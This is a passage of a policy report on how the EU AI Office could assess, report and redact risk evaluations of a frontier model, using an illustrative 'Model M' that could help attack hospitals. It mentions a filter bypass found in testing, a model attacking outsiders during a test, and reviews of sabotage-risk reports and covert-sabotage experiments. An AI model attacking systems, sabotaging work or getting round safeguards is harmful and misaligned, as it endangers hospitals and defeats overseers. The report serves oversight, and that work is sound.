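The request should also state what happens if the evidence doesn't arrive, because otherwise the provider could benefit from delay. For Model M, the AI Office sets a deadline of eight weeks. After that, it will use the upper end of the range as its estimate, which would require mitigation. In the meantime, the provider agrees to report any public bypass within a day and not to release the weights. The newer version used by the provider's staff broke into 11 networks, which is above the capability threshold, so it needs its own estimate before release.

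### The provider's reply

The provider should see the draft assessment before the AI Office decides how to respond. Except in urgent cases, the AI Office could voluntarily give the provider 21 days to reply to each draft, the same period the Commission must allow before a fine. The draft should contain each input, the evidence for it and the calculation, but leave out details that would reveal the private tests.

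A provider can point out a factual error, such as a test on the wrong version, or disagree with a judgement. The assessors must correct factual errors and repeat the calculation. For a disputed judgement, they should record both figures, the reasons and the effect on the result. Here the provider of Model M contests three inputs:

| Input | AI Office | Provider | Residual risk with the provider's figure | Outcome |
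|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 300 | 250 | €24 million | AI Office keeps 300, because the provider's figure leaves out new groups |
| Chance of getting in | 0.4 | 0.35, because it considers one network faulty | €26 million | An independent reviewer inspects the network and finds no fault |
| Added harm that safeguards remove | 70% | 85% | €16 million | Open until the second red-team exercise |

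The central estimate is already below the threshold, and none of these changes alone would raise it above. The dispute about safeguards matters most because resolving it could also bring the upper end below €50 million.

Providers have little reason to report errors that make their models look safer than they are. If the assessors correct only the mistakes that the provider points out in its reply, their risk estimates will gradually become too low. During the same 21 days, a colleague who didn't work on the assessment should therefore check the draft for errors that understate the risk.

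A member of the assessment team or an outside expert who disagrees with the conclusion should be able to add a signed note with their own estimate and the evidence that would change their mind. The head of unit still decides, and replies to the note in writing.

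## The reporting template, part by part

The assessors of Model M now have an estimate, a proposed response and a reply in which the provider disputes three of their inputs. They record all of this in the reporting template. The proposed version below has thirteen parts, which are the same for all four of the Code's risks; only the technical annexes differ. The last column shows weak entries, which look complete but give an official almost no information.

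| Part | What goes in it | Why a decision needs it | A weak entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision summary | One page with the answer, the risk, the assessors' confidence, the response and its deadline | Many officials will read nothing else | "Testing of Model M has now finished." |
| 2. Model and configuration | Exact version, safeguards on or off, tools attached, who can use each version | A result applies only to the version that the testers ran | "Model M (latest version)" |
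| 3. Scope and access | What prompted the assessment, which risk it covers, who did the work, who limited the access and time | A low score means less if the testers had only three days | "The provider cooperated fully." |
| 4. Scenarios and thresholds | The path from use to harm; each threshold, the date someone set it and the response it triggers | Officials can check that nobody moved a threshold after seeing the results | "We considered a range of cyber threats." |
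| 5. Tests and conditions | For each test: purpose, tasks, a sample task, prompts, tools, budget, attempts, scoring rule | Another team has to be able to repeat the test | "We used industry-standard benchmarks." |
| 6. Results with intervals | Successes and attempts, 95% intervals, human scores, cases of cheating | A difference between two models may be chance | "30%" |
| 7. Safeguards | Each safeguard, how testers attacked it, how long a bypass took, how many harmless requests it blocked | The residual risk depends on them | "The model has robust filters." |
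| 8. Estimate | Likelihood and harm with and without safeguards, the range, every input | Officials compare this figure with the threshold | "Moderate" |
| 9. Reasoning | How the evidence leads to the conclusion, what counted most, what the assessors set aside and why | Lawyers have to defend each step, and critics must be able to attack it | "On balance, the risk is acceptable." |
| 10. Dissent and provider's reply | Signed notes, disputed inputs, the effect of each on the result | The decision may depend on one contested judgement | "The team reached a consensus." |
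| 11. Gaps | What nobody tested, and whether each gap makes the risk look higher or lower | An untested danger can look like an absent one | "More research would be useful." |
| 12. Conditions that would change the conclusion | Events or results, each with a figure and a person who watches for it | The AI Office has to know when to reopen the case | "If circumstances change significantly" |
| 13. Version record | Date, authors, approval, each change and the reason for it | A decision has to cite the version that officials relied on | "Updated in March." |

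The assessors complete parts 2 to 4 before testing starts, mostly by copying from the scoping record and the workshop's results. They write part 1 last. A screening pass needs only parts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 11 and 13, and its report should fit on two or three pages. Compliance findings go in a separate record, so the template has no part for them.

### Commitment 7, measure by measure

Most of these parts have a counterpart in Commitment 7 of the Code, which sets out what a signatory must put in its Model Report. If the template covers the same topics, officials can easily compare the provider's report with their own. The table summarises the commitment's seven measures, using the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

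| Measure | What the signatory provides | Template parts |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, abilities and intended behaviour; its expected uses; the differences between its versions | 2 |
| 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin; when that justification would no longer hold; how the provider decided to proceed | 4, 9, 12 |
| 7.3 | The risk scenarios and estimates; all relevant test results and how testers obtained them; the safeguards and their limits; development plans for the next six months | 3 to 8, 11 |
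| 7.4 | Reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having no external evaluator | 3, 10 |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the risk more widely, such as a much more efficient model design | 12 |
| 7.6 | Updates when the justification weakens and, with some exceptions, every six months for the provider's most capable models; a log of changes | 13 |
| 7.7 | Access for the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them | 13 |

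Under Measure 7.7, a signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report covering at least Measures 7.2 and 7.5. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the provider's reasons for releasing a model but not the test results behind them. Until the full report arrives, the assessors should mark parts 5 to 8 as open rather than fill them in from the provider's summary.

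Measure 7.2 requires the provider to argue for one particular conclusion, which is also a weakness of safety cases. Part 9 of the template instead starts with a question and includes the evidence against the answer.

The Code allows estimates in words or as a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. The template requires numbers wherever the assessors can defend them. For loss of control, part 8 may contain a threshold and a result for each barrier instead of a yearly sum.

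The Model Documentation Form in the *Code of Practice*'s transparency chapter indicates whether each item is for firms that build on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. Whoever fills in an entry in the template should likewise mark who it is for, while they still remember what is sensitive. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), also says evaluators should decide deliberately what to withhold. Recording these decisions early makes it much easier to prepare a redacted version later.

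### What STREAM adds

Commitment 7 covers a provider's whole risk assessment but goes into little detail about individual tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation. The team revised its draft after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

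Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a full requirement, worth one. For example, a provider meets the minimum for the model version criterion by naming the versions it tested and stating whether each was identical to the released one. If it tested only an earlier version, it must also estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released model's to get the full point.

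Commitment 7 and STREAM differ on several points that matter for the template:

| Question | Commitment 7 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| How certain are the scores? | No mention of intervals | An interval or similar measure, and the number of runs |
| What do the tasks look like? | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | At least one task with an answer, and whether it is typical |
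| What would change the conclusion? | Future conditions that would undermine it | Results that would have led to a different one, and whether the provider registered them in advance |
| Did anyone disagree? | Any available reports by external evaluators | Notable disagreements and how the provider dealt with them |
| What comes next? | Plans for developing the model over six months | Likely performance in three to six months, and also in one to two years for open weights |
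| Can information be elsewhere? | Yes, by reference to earlier reports to the AI Office | No, only what is in the report counts |

The template takes the stricter rule in most rows. For what would change the conclusion, it needs both rules, one covering test results and the other covering future conditions. The thresholds in part 4, which the workshop set before testing, already cover the results. Part 12 adds a future condition by stating that a public bypass of the safeguards reopens the case, so that the conclusion doesn't stand once its evidence is out of date.

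STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and it has no fields for calculating a risk. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. For tests in which a model uses tools, the assessors would also have to describe the test environment and how it is isolated.

For part 5, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends stating each evaluation's purpose and what it leaves out. If testers refine a test set-up over several rounds, they should record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether Model M scored 6 out of 20 on the first prompt or the fiftieth.

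### What published reports leave out

Three published reports show which fields providers tend to leave empty. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three reports were published before STREAM existed. The three companies were among the most open at the time, so the results probably overstate how open the industry was in spring 2025. The results are also too old to show how the same companies report today.

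Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and 8 of those fully. No report met the other seven, which included providing a sample question, the full details of elicitation and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. No single evaluation met as many as 16. The best-documented one in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

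Three examples from the study show how an omission can mislead a reader:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. In the harder version, where the model has to find all the correct answers, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Once Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead of them on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three.
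- Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

A sentence or a column would have fixed the first two omissions. The third is harder to fix because publishing a real question could help an attacker, but McCaslin and colleagues accept a question with its dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

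### Uplift and named responses

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three obstacles to oversight. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. They address trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public release. The AI Office has little insight into how providers monitor and act on new findings about biological risk. GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritises five areas: trusted access, monitoring after release, tests of safeguards, capability thresholds with named responses, and a standard format for reporting uplift. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

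A standard format for reporting uplift would need at least the task, the participants, the tools each group used, the models and their date, the success rates with and without the model, and the ratio of those rates with its interval. An entry for the novice biology trial described earlier could read: "Three core laboratory tasks; 153 novices; language models and internet versus internet alone; models from mid-2025; 5.2% versus 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)." An official could see from this entry that the study is old and the interval is wide. The summary "no significant uplift" would also be accurate, but it would omit both facts.

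METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for providers that follow the Code, gives an example of thresholds with named responses. A framework contains a company's rules for all its models, while a Model Report applies those rules to one model. A model reaches METR's example tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the provider must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the provider must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse, and filter its inputs and outputs.

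METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the measures may not be sufficient. But the structure is useful for part 4 of the template, because if a threshold has no set response, a model reaching it only leads to another discussion. The entry for Model M therefore reads: "10 of 20 networks: full risk estimate. €50 million of added harm a year: the provider must reduce the risk."

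### Writing for the people who decide

The first line should state what the AI Office will do, and the second should state the risk. Officials need the conclusion first because it determines which evidence is worth checking, even though assessors usually reach it last and find it natural to write in that order.

Words for likelihood need fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. But in experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many readers took the panel's "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers.

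The IPCC's categories overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". The template can use the same words with separate ranges, so that every probability has one name:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% to under 99% |
| Likely | 66% to under 90% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to under 66% |
| Unlikely | 10% to under 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1% to under 10% |
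| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

A report should always give the numerical probability after the likelihood phrase. For Model M, the chance that the residual risk exceeds the threshold is 31%, which counts as "unlikely". That word would reassure many officials, even though 31% is a high probability for a severe harm. Slightly different weights in the calculation could have given 34% and a different phrase. The phrases are also too coarse for rare disasters. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is "exceptionally unlikely", but it is ten times the limit that the workshop set for attacks costing more than €1 billion.

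Confidence is a separate matter. An assessor can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and have little confidence in a 50% chance that criminals will get around a filter. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. For a regulator, it helps to add a number. The proposal here is to compare both ends of the range with the central estimate:

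- High confidence: both ends are within a factor of 1.5.
- Medium confidence: both are within a factor of 3, but at least one is outside 1.5.
- Low confidence: at least one end is further away.

Model M's central estimate is €31 million, but confidence is low because the range is wide, from €7.5 million to €106 million. Overconfident experts can produce a narrow range from poor evidence, so the summary must also name the main source of uncertainty, and a reviewer can lower the confidence level but not raise it.

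The choice of unit can make the same harm look large or small. Model M's €31 million sounds alarming as a 78% increase over the baseline, but trivial as about 7 cents a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. "About 8 more successful attacks on hospitals a year, on top of about 10" is easier to judge, because a health minister knows what one such attack does to a hospital. The cost in euros can come after the number of attacks.

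Officials will also ask whether the new model is worse than the last one. If the tests or their conditions have changed since then, the assessors should rerun the standard set-up on the previous model. They should also state whether the two models' ranges overlap.

Finally, every claim on the first page needs a pointer to the part that supports it. To test these pointers, the team can ask a colleague to pick three claims at random and look for the evidence. If the colleague can't find it within five minutes, a lawyer preparing for court probably won't either.

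### Model M on one page

All entries are illustrative. The figures for the previous model and one assessor's dissent are new, and the other figures come from the earlier calculation.

| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Model M may stay on the market for now. Within eight weeks, the provider must show that its safeguards stop criminals who can pay for a bypass. Otherwise the AI Office will require it to reduce the risk. | Part 9 |
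| Question | Could a group with no expert staff use Model M, version 1.3, to attack hospitals in several member states? | Parts 3, 4 |
| Harm with safeguards | About 8 more successful attacks a year, on top of about 10 without AI. They would cost about €31 million (range: 2 to 26 attacks, €7.5 million to €106 million). | Part 8 |
| Harm if the safeguards fail | About 26 more attacks a year, costing about €104 million. | Parts 7, 8 |
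| Threshold | €50 million of added harm a year, set before testing. The harm with safeguards is unlikely (31%) to exceed it. | Parts 4, 8 |
| Confidence | Low, mainly because nobody knows how many groups could buy a bypass. | Parts 7, 11 |
| Previous model | About €12 million a year (range: €3 million to €45 million). The ranges overlap, so the increase is uncertain. | Parts 8, 13 |
| Effect of each option | Waiting eight weeks: about one more attack, costing about €5 million, or €16 million at the top of the range. Restricting access to vetted customers now: probably less harm, but other customers lose the service. | Part 9 |
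| Disagreement | The provider disputes three inputs. Changing any one of them would give €16 million to €26 million. One of the three assessors would require mitigation now, because someone could post a bypass online at any time. | Part 10 |
| Not in these figures | Deaths and delayed operations; rare attacks costing more than €1 billion; the newer version that the provider's staff use. | Part 11 |
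| What would change the decision | A public bypass, or evidence that the safeguards remove less than 52% of the added harm: require mitigation. Evidence that they remove at least 72%: accept with conditions. | Part 12 |

A minister can read this page in about two minutes and see both what the model could do without its safeguards and what risk remains with them. The line on options is the one assessors are most likely to leave out, because it goes beyond measurement. But without it, an official can't compare the cost of waiting with the cost of acting. The €5 million is eight weeks' share of the yearly €31 million.

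The 6 out of 20 networks and the 97% of blocked requests appear in the full report but not on the first page, where an official might mistake them for the risk itself.

### The same page done badly

Read from top to bottom, the left column is a complete summary of the same assessment. Much of it is accurate.

| Sentence on the page | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Model M is an advanced AI model whose provider is strongly committed to safety." | The page opens with background, and the assessors repeat the provider's opinion of itself. |
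| "The AI Office carried out extensive tests over eight weeks." | Effort isn't a result. A long test can still miss the danger. |
| "The model scored 30% in cyber tests." | The reader doesn't learn what the tasks were, whether the safeguards were on or how people did. With 20 networks, the interval runs from 15% to 52%. |
| "Its safeguards blocked 97% of harmful requests." | The figure is correct but doesn't measure what matters. Two specialists found a reliable bypass in 30 hours. |
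| "The overall risk is moderate." | Nobody can compare "moderate" with a threshold of €50 million. |
| "In the worst case, damage could reach €106 million." | The central estimate is missing, as is the period. The figure is also the top of the assessors' range for a yearly average, so a bad year could cost more. |
| "The experts broadly supported this assessment." | "Broadly" hides one assessor's dissent and the provider's three objections. |
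| "The provider has submitted all the required documents, so the model can remain available." | A complete file shows nothing about the risk. |
| "The AI Office will continue to monitor the situation closely." | There is no deadline, no named person and no event that would lead to action. |

An official who approved the model based on this page couldn't explain later what they had accepted. The page would also fit almost any other model with a few numbers changed, which is good evidence that the assessors never set out their reasoning.

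### The box-ticking objection

A fixed form can make these faults more common. Once people know which fields a reviewer checks, they can write an acceptable sentence for each without thinking about the model. A language model could fill in all thirteen parts in a few minutes. A form also directs attention towards the dangers its designers had in mind. Before the summer of 2026, few designers would have included a field for whether the model attacked outsiders during the test.

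McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking concrete questions. They ask what experience the question-writers had and whether someone independent reviewed the answers, rather than how the developers built the test. Their fill-in template also contains forced choices, such as whether the evaluators did or did not register their interpretation before they saw the results. A provider therefore can't leave the subject out, although it can still lie.

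The template helps with missing information but not with bad judgement. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are highly flawed. Even checking whether the information is there takes judgement. Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most evaluations independently, discussed the differences as a group of three and settled a few by majority vote. An AI Office employee who quickly checks off thirteen headings would notice much less.

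The parts for reasoning and dissent are harder to fill with stock phrases. In part 9, for example, the assessors have to explain why a score of 6 networks led them to estimate a 0.4 chance of getting in. A reviewer can test the entry by covering the model's name and asking whether the text would fit another model. If it would, the assessors have to rewrite it.

Part 10 lets people who noticed a problem record it where the head of unit can't edit it. But this part can also become a formality. Under STREAM, a provider can meet the minimum by stating that no notable disagreement arose, and a team under time pressure will be tempted to write this every time. The AI Office can watch for this. If real disagreement arises in one assessment out of five, the chance of seeing none in 20 assessments is about 1% (0.8^20). After 20 reports without a dissenting note, someone outside the team should ask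 the assessors privately whether they feel free to write one.

These two parts make box-ticking harder to do and easier to detect. This justifies using a form, but not relying on it. Part 11 should also end with an open question about any concerns the assessors had that no other part covers, so that they can report new kinds of danger. The AI Office should avoid giving reports a total score for completeness. Under a points system like STREAM's, a provider could make up for not explaining what would overturn its conclusion by adding details about its graders, although the explanation matters far more to the decision.

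## Preparing the redacted version

Model M's completed template contains the layout of the 20 private networks, a working bypass of the provider's filters and the name of the patient-record software in the hospital scenario. The AI Office can't publish any of these. But if officials black out every sensitive passage without replacing it, readers can't check the conclusion. The AI Office therefore needs rules on what it may remove, what it must put in place of the removed text and what it must always leave in.

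### The rules that apply

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists the interests that this duty protects: intellectual property, business information and trade secrets; the effective implementation of the Act; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. According to the *Code of Practice*, recipients of a provider's documentation must also protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The full version of Model M's report needs the same protection because criminals would want to steal it.

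Lawyers disagree about how much evidence a company needs to claim trade secrecy under Article 78. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the article for requiring little. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the law requires more. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case, the Court of Justice also refused to let a company defeat a right of access merely by invoking trade secrecy. Margoni and King conclude that the provider should substantiate each claim, and that an authority should rule on it, record its reasons and keep disclosure as full as possible.

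This procedure was developed for public summaries of training data, so applying it to risk assessments extends it beyond its original use. The two views are compatible because the blog post describes practice, while Margoni and King describe what the law requires. The AI Office can bring practice closer to the law by rejecting claims that come without evidence.

The Code's Measure 10.2 covers what providers publish themselves. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a Model Report's summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly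 safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Measure 10.2 doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. It also doesn't bind the AI Office, which can hold itself to a higher standard.

People can also ask the Commission for the full version under Regulation 1049/2001, on public access to EU documents. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and must release any part that no exception covers. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or someone's privacy. If disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, it must still release the text where the public interest in disclosure is overriding. An official who labels a trade secret as "security" therefore removes the public-interest test. In merger and State aid cases, EU courts let the Commission presume that the whole file is confidential. It is unclear whether they would accept the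 same presumption for evaluations under the AI Act.

### Medicines and online platforms

In two other fields, EU law gives the first decision on redactions to different people. One field is medicines. Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published the clinical reports that companies submit for a medicine's approval. A company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and the Agency decides. By its own count, the Agency accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions proposed in the first year, and about one published page in 10,000 contained a commercial redaction. In 2020 the Court of Justice rejected two companies' attempts to stop the Agency from releasing their study reports, holding that a company must show specifically how disclosure would harm it.

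Publishing redacted clinical reports takes a lot of staff time. The European Medicines Agency suspended publication at the end of 2018 because of its move from London to Amsterdam and, except for COVID-19 medicines, didn't resume until 2023. The Agency redacts little of these reports, but AI reports will need more redaction because clinical reports rarely contain information that would help someone carry out an attack.

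Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines redact their own risk assessments and audit reports. They may remove confidential information and details that would make the service vulnerable, undermine public security or harm users. They must send the Commission the complete reports and their reasons for the redactions, but the public doesn't see those reasons. The first platforms had to assess their risks by August 2023, but the public couldn't read the results until November 2024 because publication comes after the audit. Civil-society groups then complained that the reports were hard to compare and contained few figures on whether the safeguards worked.

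The approach used for medicines suits the AI Office better, if it has enough staff. That approach also needs a deadline, because after 15 months most customers would probably be using a newer AI model. The AI Office could publish the redacted version within 30 working days of its decision. The provider would mark its confidentiality claims during the 21 days it has to reply to the draft. Because publication can't be undone, the AI Office would wait ten working days after rejecting a claim before publishing, so that the provider could go to court.

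### Six grounds for removal

The rules in this table are a proposal. Whoever claims a ground has to do so for each passage, not for a whole chapter.

| Ground | Who may claim it | Proof | How long it lasts | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help someone cause harm | AI Office, contractor, provider, security authorities | An expert names the step in the risk model that the detail would make easier and confirms that it isn't easy to find | Review every year | A task class, such as "adapting attack code to an unfamiliar network" |
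| Private test items | AI Office, contractor | The test is still in use | Until the AI Office retires the item, unless it is dangerous | A specimen item, with the number and type of the rest |
| Weaknesses in safeguards not yet fixed | Provider, AI Office | Testers show that the weakness still works | Until the provider fixes it, with new proof every 90 days | The effort it takes, such as "less than a week for two specialists" |
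| Trade secrets | Provider, or another firm that owns the secret | The Directive's three conditions, and what a competitor could do with the information | Three years, renewable with new proof | A range for a number, or a neutral label for a name |
| Personal data | The person concerned, AI Office | The passage identifies someone, and readers don't need to know who | Usually permanent | Role and experience |
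| Classified material | The authority that classified it | That authority confirms the classification in writing | Until it lifts the classification | A wording or range that the authority approves |

Some people need the harmful details more than the public does. Before publishing anything, the AI Office should tell the maker of the patient-record software and the hospitals' security teams about any flaw that Model M found in the real product. It should also immediately give the provider the full bypass method.

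The 90 days follow a common deadline in software security, where researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. If the weakness is still open after 90 days, the AI Office should say so publicly, which gives the provider a reason to hurry. It shouldn't publish a working bypass just because the deadline has passed.

Providers will be tempted to describe embarrassing results as trade secrets. A poor score may drive customers away, but competitors usually can't learn how to build anything from it. When a detail really is secret, a neutral label can protect it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one of its models only as "Model 2".

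### What has to stay

Whatever the reason for removing material, the public version must contain eight items. The right-hand column gives an illustrative example of the minimum acceptable content for Model M.

| Content | Least acceptable wording |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A group with no expert staff extorts money from hospitals through a flaw in widely used software. |
| Threshold | €50 million of added harm a year, set before testing. |
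| Type of test | Private simulation of company networks. |
| Conditions | Version 1.3, safeguards off, with a command line and common hacking tools but no internet connection. |
| Result band | 5 to 9 of 20 networks. The capability threshold is 10. |
| Confidence | Low. The range runs from €7.5 million to €106 million. |
| Conclusion | The model may stay on the market for now. The provider has eight weeks to supply evidence on its safeguards. |
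| Known gaps | The test had no human defenders. The estimate leaves out deaths and rare, very severe attacks. |

The limits of result bands must be fixed before the test, and each threshold must be the lower limit of a band. With bands of 0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–20, readers can see that Model M scored below the threshold of 10. If the AI Office could choose a band after the test, it might publish "5 to 12", which doesn't show whether the model reached the threshold. The AI Office should publish the exact score where it reveals nothing sensitive.

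In rare cases, one of the eight items may be classified, for example a scenario based on secret intelligence. The AI Office should then state on the first page which item is missing. An independent reviewer with security clearance should read the full version and publish an opinion on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

### The redaction log

The redaction log is a public list with one entry for each removal. Each entry records the kind of material removed, the reason for removing it, what replaced it and how the removal affects the conclusion. Each gap in the text is marked with its entry number, so readers can see which passages are complete.

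METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives four criteria for judging redactions: their scope, whether the stated reasons for them are right, whether they balance the company's interests and the public's fairly, and whether they are material to any disagreement with the report's claims. The log covers the first two directly, and its column on the conclusion covers materiality. An independent reviewer has to judge the balance of interests.

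The log for Model M could begin like this (illustrative):

| No. | Material removed | Ground | Substitute | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method for getting past the filters | Unfixed weakness | Time and skills it took | Partial: readers can't check how easily others could repeat it |
| 2 | Name of the patient-record software | Harmful detail | "A system that hospitals in several member states use" | None |
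| 3 | Layout of 18 of the 20 networks | Private test | Two networks chosen at random, and the specification for all 20 | Partial: readers can't check how hard the others are |
| 4 | Model M's size and training method | Trade secret | None needed | None |
| 5 | Names of the novices who took the test | Personal data | Their education and experience | None |
| 6 | Police intelligence on criminal groups | Classified | "About 40 groups, possibly 20 to 80" | Large: the estimate depends on this number |

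To fill in the last column, the AI Office can give the redacted version to a colleague who hasn't seen the full one and ask which response the evidence supports. If the colleague would choose a different response, at least one redaction removed too much. An outside reviewer also needs to check the removed material for entries with a large effect, such as the sixth.

### Redaction in Anthropic's Risk Reports

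Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting them, and allows others. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and could object if the public version were misleading.

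The policy requires a full outside review whenever a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. It is a good test, but Anthropic's own leadership and governing bodies decide whether a report meets it. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request an outside review of all or part of any report, though that review may stay private.

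The published reviews have mostly approved of the redactions. In the 2025 pilot, METR found them small, marked in place and justified on balance. It recommended summarising the removed information about how much the models' capabilities differed. The final report then stated that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power behind one model, but did not give the figure. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praised the report for showing which of the company's beliefs rested on redacted evidence.

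METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR questioned the reasons given for two of them. One passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and a passage removed for public safety also concerned Anthropic's operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

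Other missing information mattered more. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, but some of the answers never appeared in the report. One was that an automated scan for harmful incentives in training had failed on 4% of the training environments. Another was that methodological problems had probably inflated the model's score in an experiment on covert sabotage. METR softened or dropped several criticisms because of answers like these, but did not review whether Anthropic should have included them in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on, although the report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence.

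The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. The AI Office's log should also list any evidence that influenced the assessors but isn't in the full version, such as a phone call with the provider's engineers.

The company's control over its reviewers is another weakness. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact their text. They say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change, and they expect different terms in future. Even an unused veto can make reviewers more cautious, and readers can't tell whether this one did. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

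The August 2026 report shows what a company can disclose about a safeguard that failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that this lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off alert logging. Anthropic later used a model to check the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate tests, and a manual review of the remaining 62 found no clearly worrying misuse.

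Anthropic raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". An account of a past failure gives attackers little to use. If companies could keep such failures secret forever, the public wouldn't know that the February estimate had been too favourable.

### Model M's public page

A good summary page contains few secrets, so most of it can stay as it is. All entries are illustrative.

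| Item | Public wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Within eight weeks, the provider must show that its safeguards stop well-funded criminals." Rest unchanged. | The original mentions paying for a bypass, which hints at an easy way in while the weakness is open. |
| Question | Unchanged | Readers need the scenario and the version. |
| Harm with safeguards | Unchanged | The provider wanted to remove the upper end of the range. The AI Office refused, because the decision depends on it. |
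| Harm if the safeguards fail | Unchanged | The figure shows how much depends on the safeguards but not how to defeat them. |
| Threshold | Unchanged | Must stay. |
| Confidence | "Low, mainly because nobody knows how many groups could get past the safeguards." | The original mentions buying a bypass. |
| Previous model | Unchanged | The provider called the comparison damaging, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. |
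| Effect of each option | Unchanged | Customers and hospitals need to know what a delay costs. |
| Disagreement | "One of the three assessors would require mitigation now, because the safeguards could fail without warning." Rest unchanged. | The original suggests that a bypass may soon appear online. |
| Not in these figures | "A version that is not on the market" replaces "the newer version that the provider's staff use". Rest unchanged. | The provider's release plans are confidential, but the gap in the assessment isn't. |
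| What would change the decision | Unchanged | The percentages set a test for the provider and don't help an attacker. |

Four of the eleven lines change, and none loses a number. The AI Office restores the original wording in three of them once the provider has fixed the weakness. The evidence column also stays, with the log numbers of any gaps in the parts it refers to.

### A redaction that goes too far

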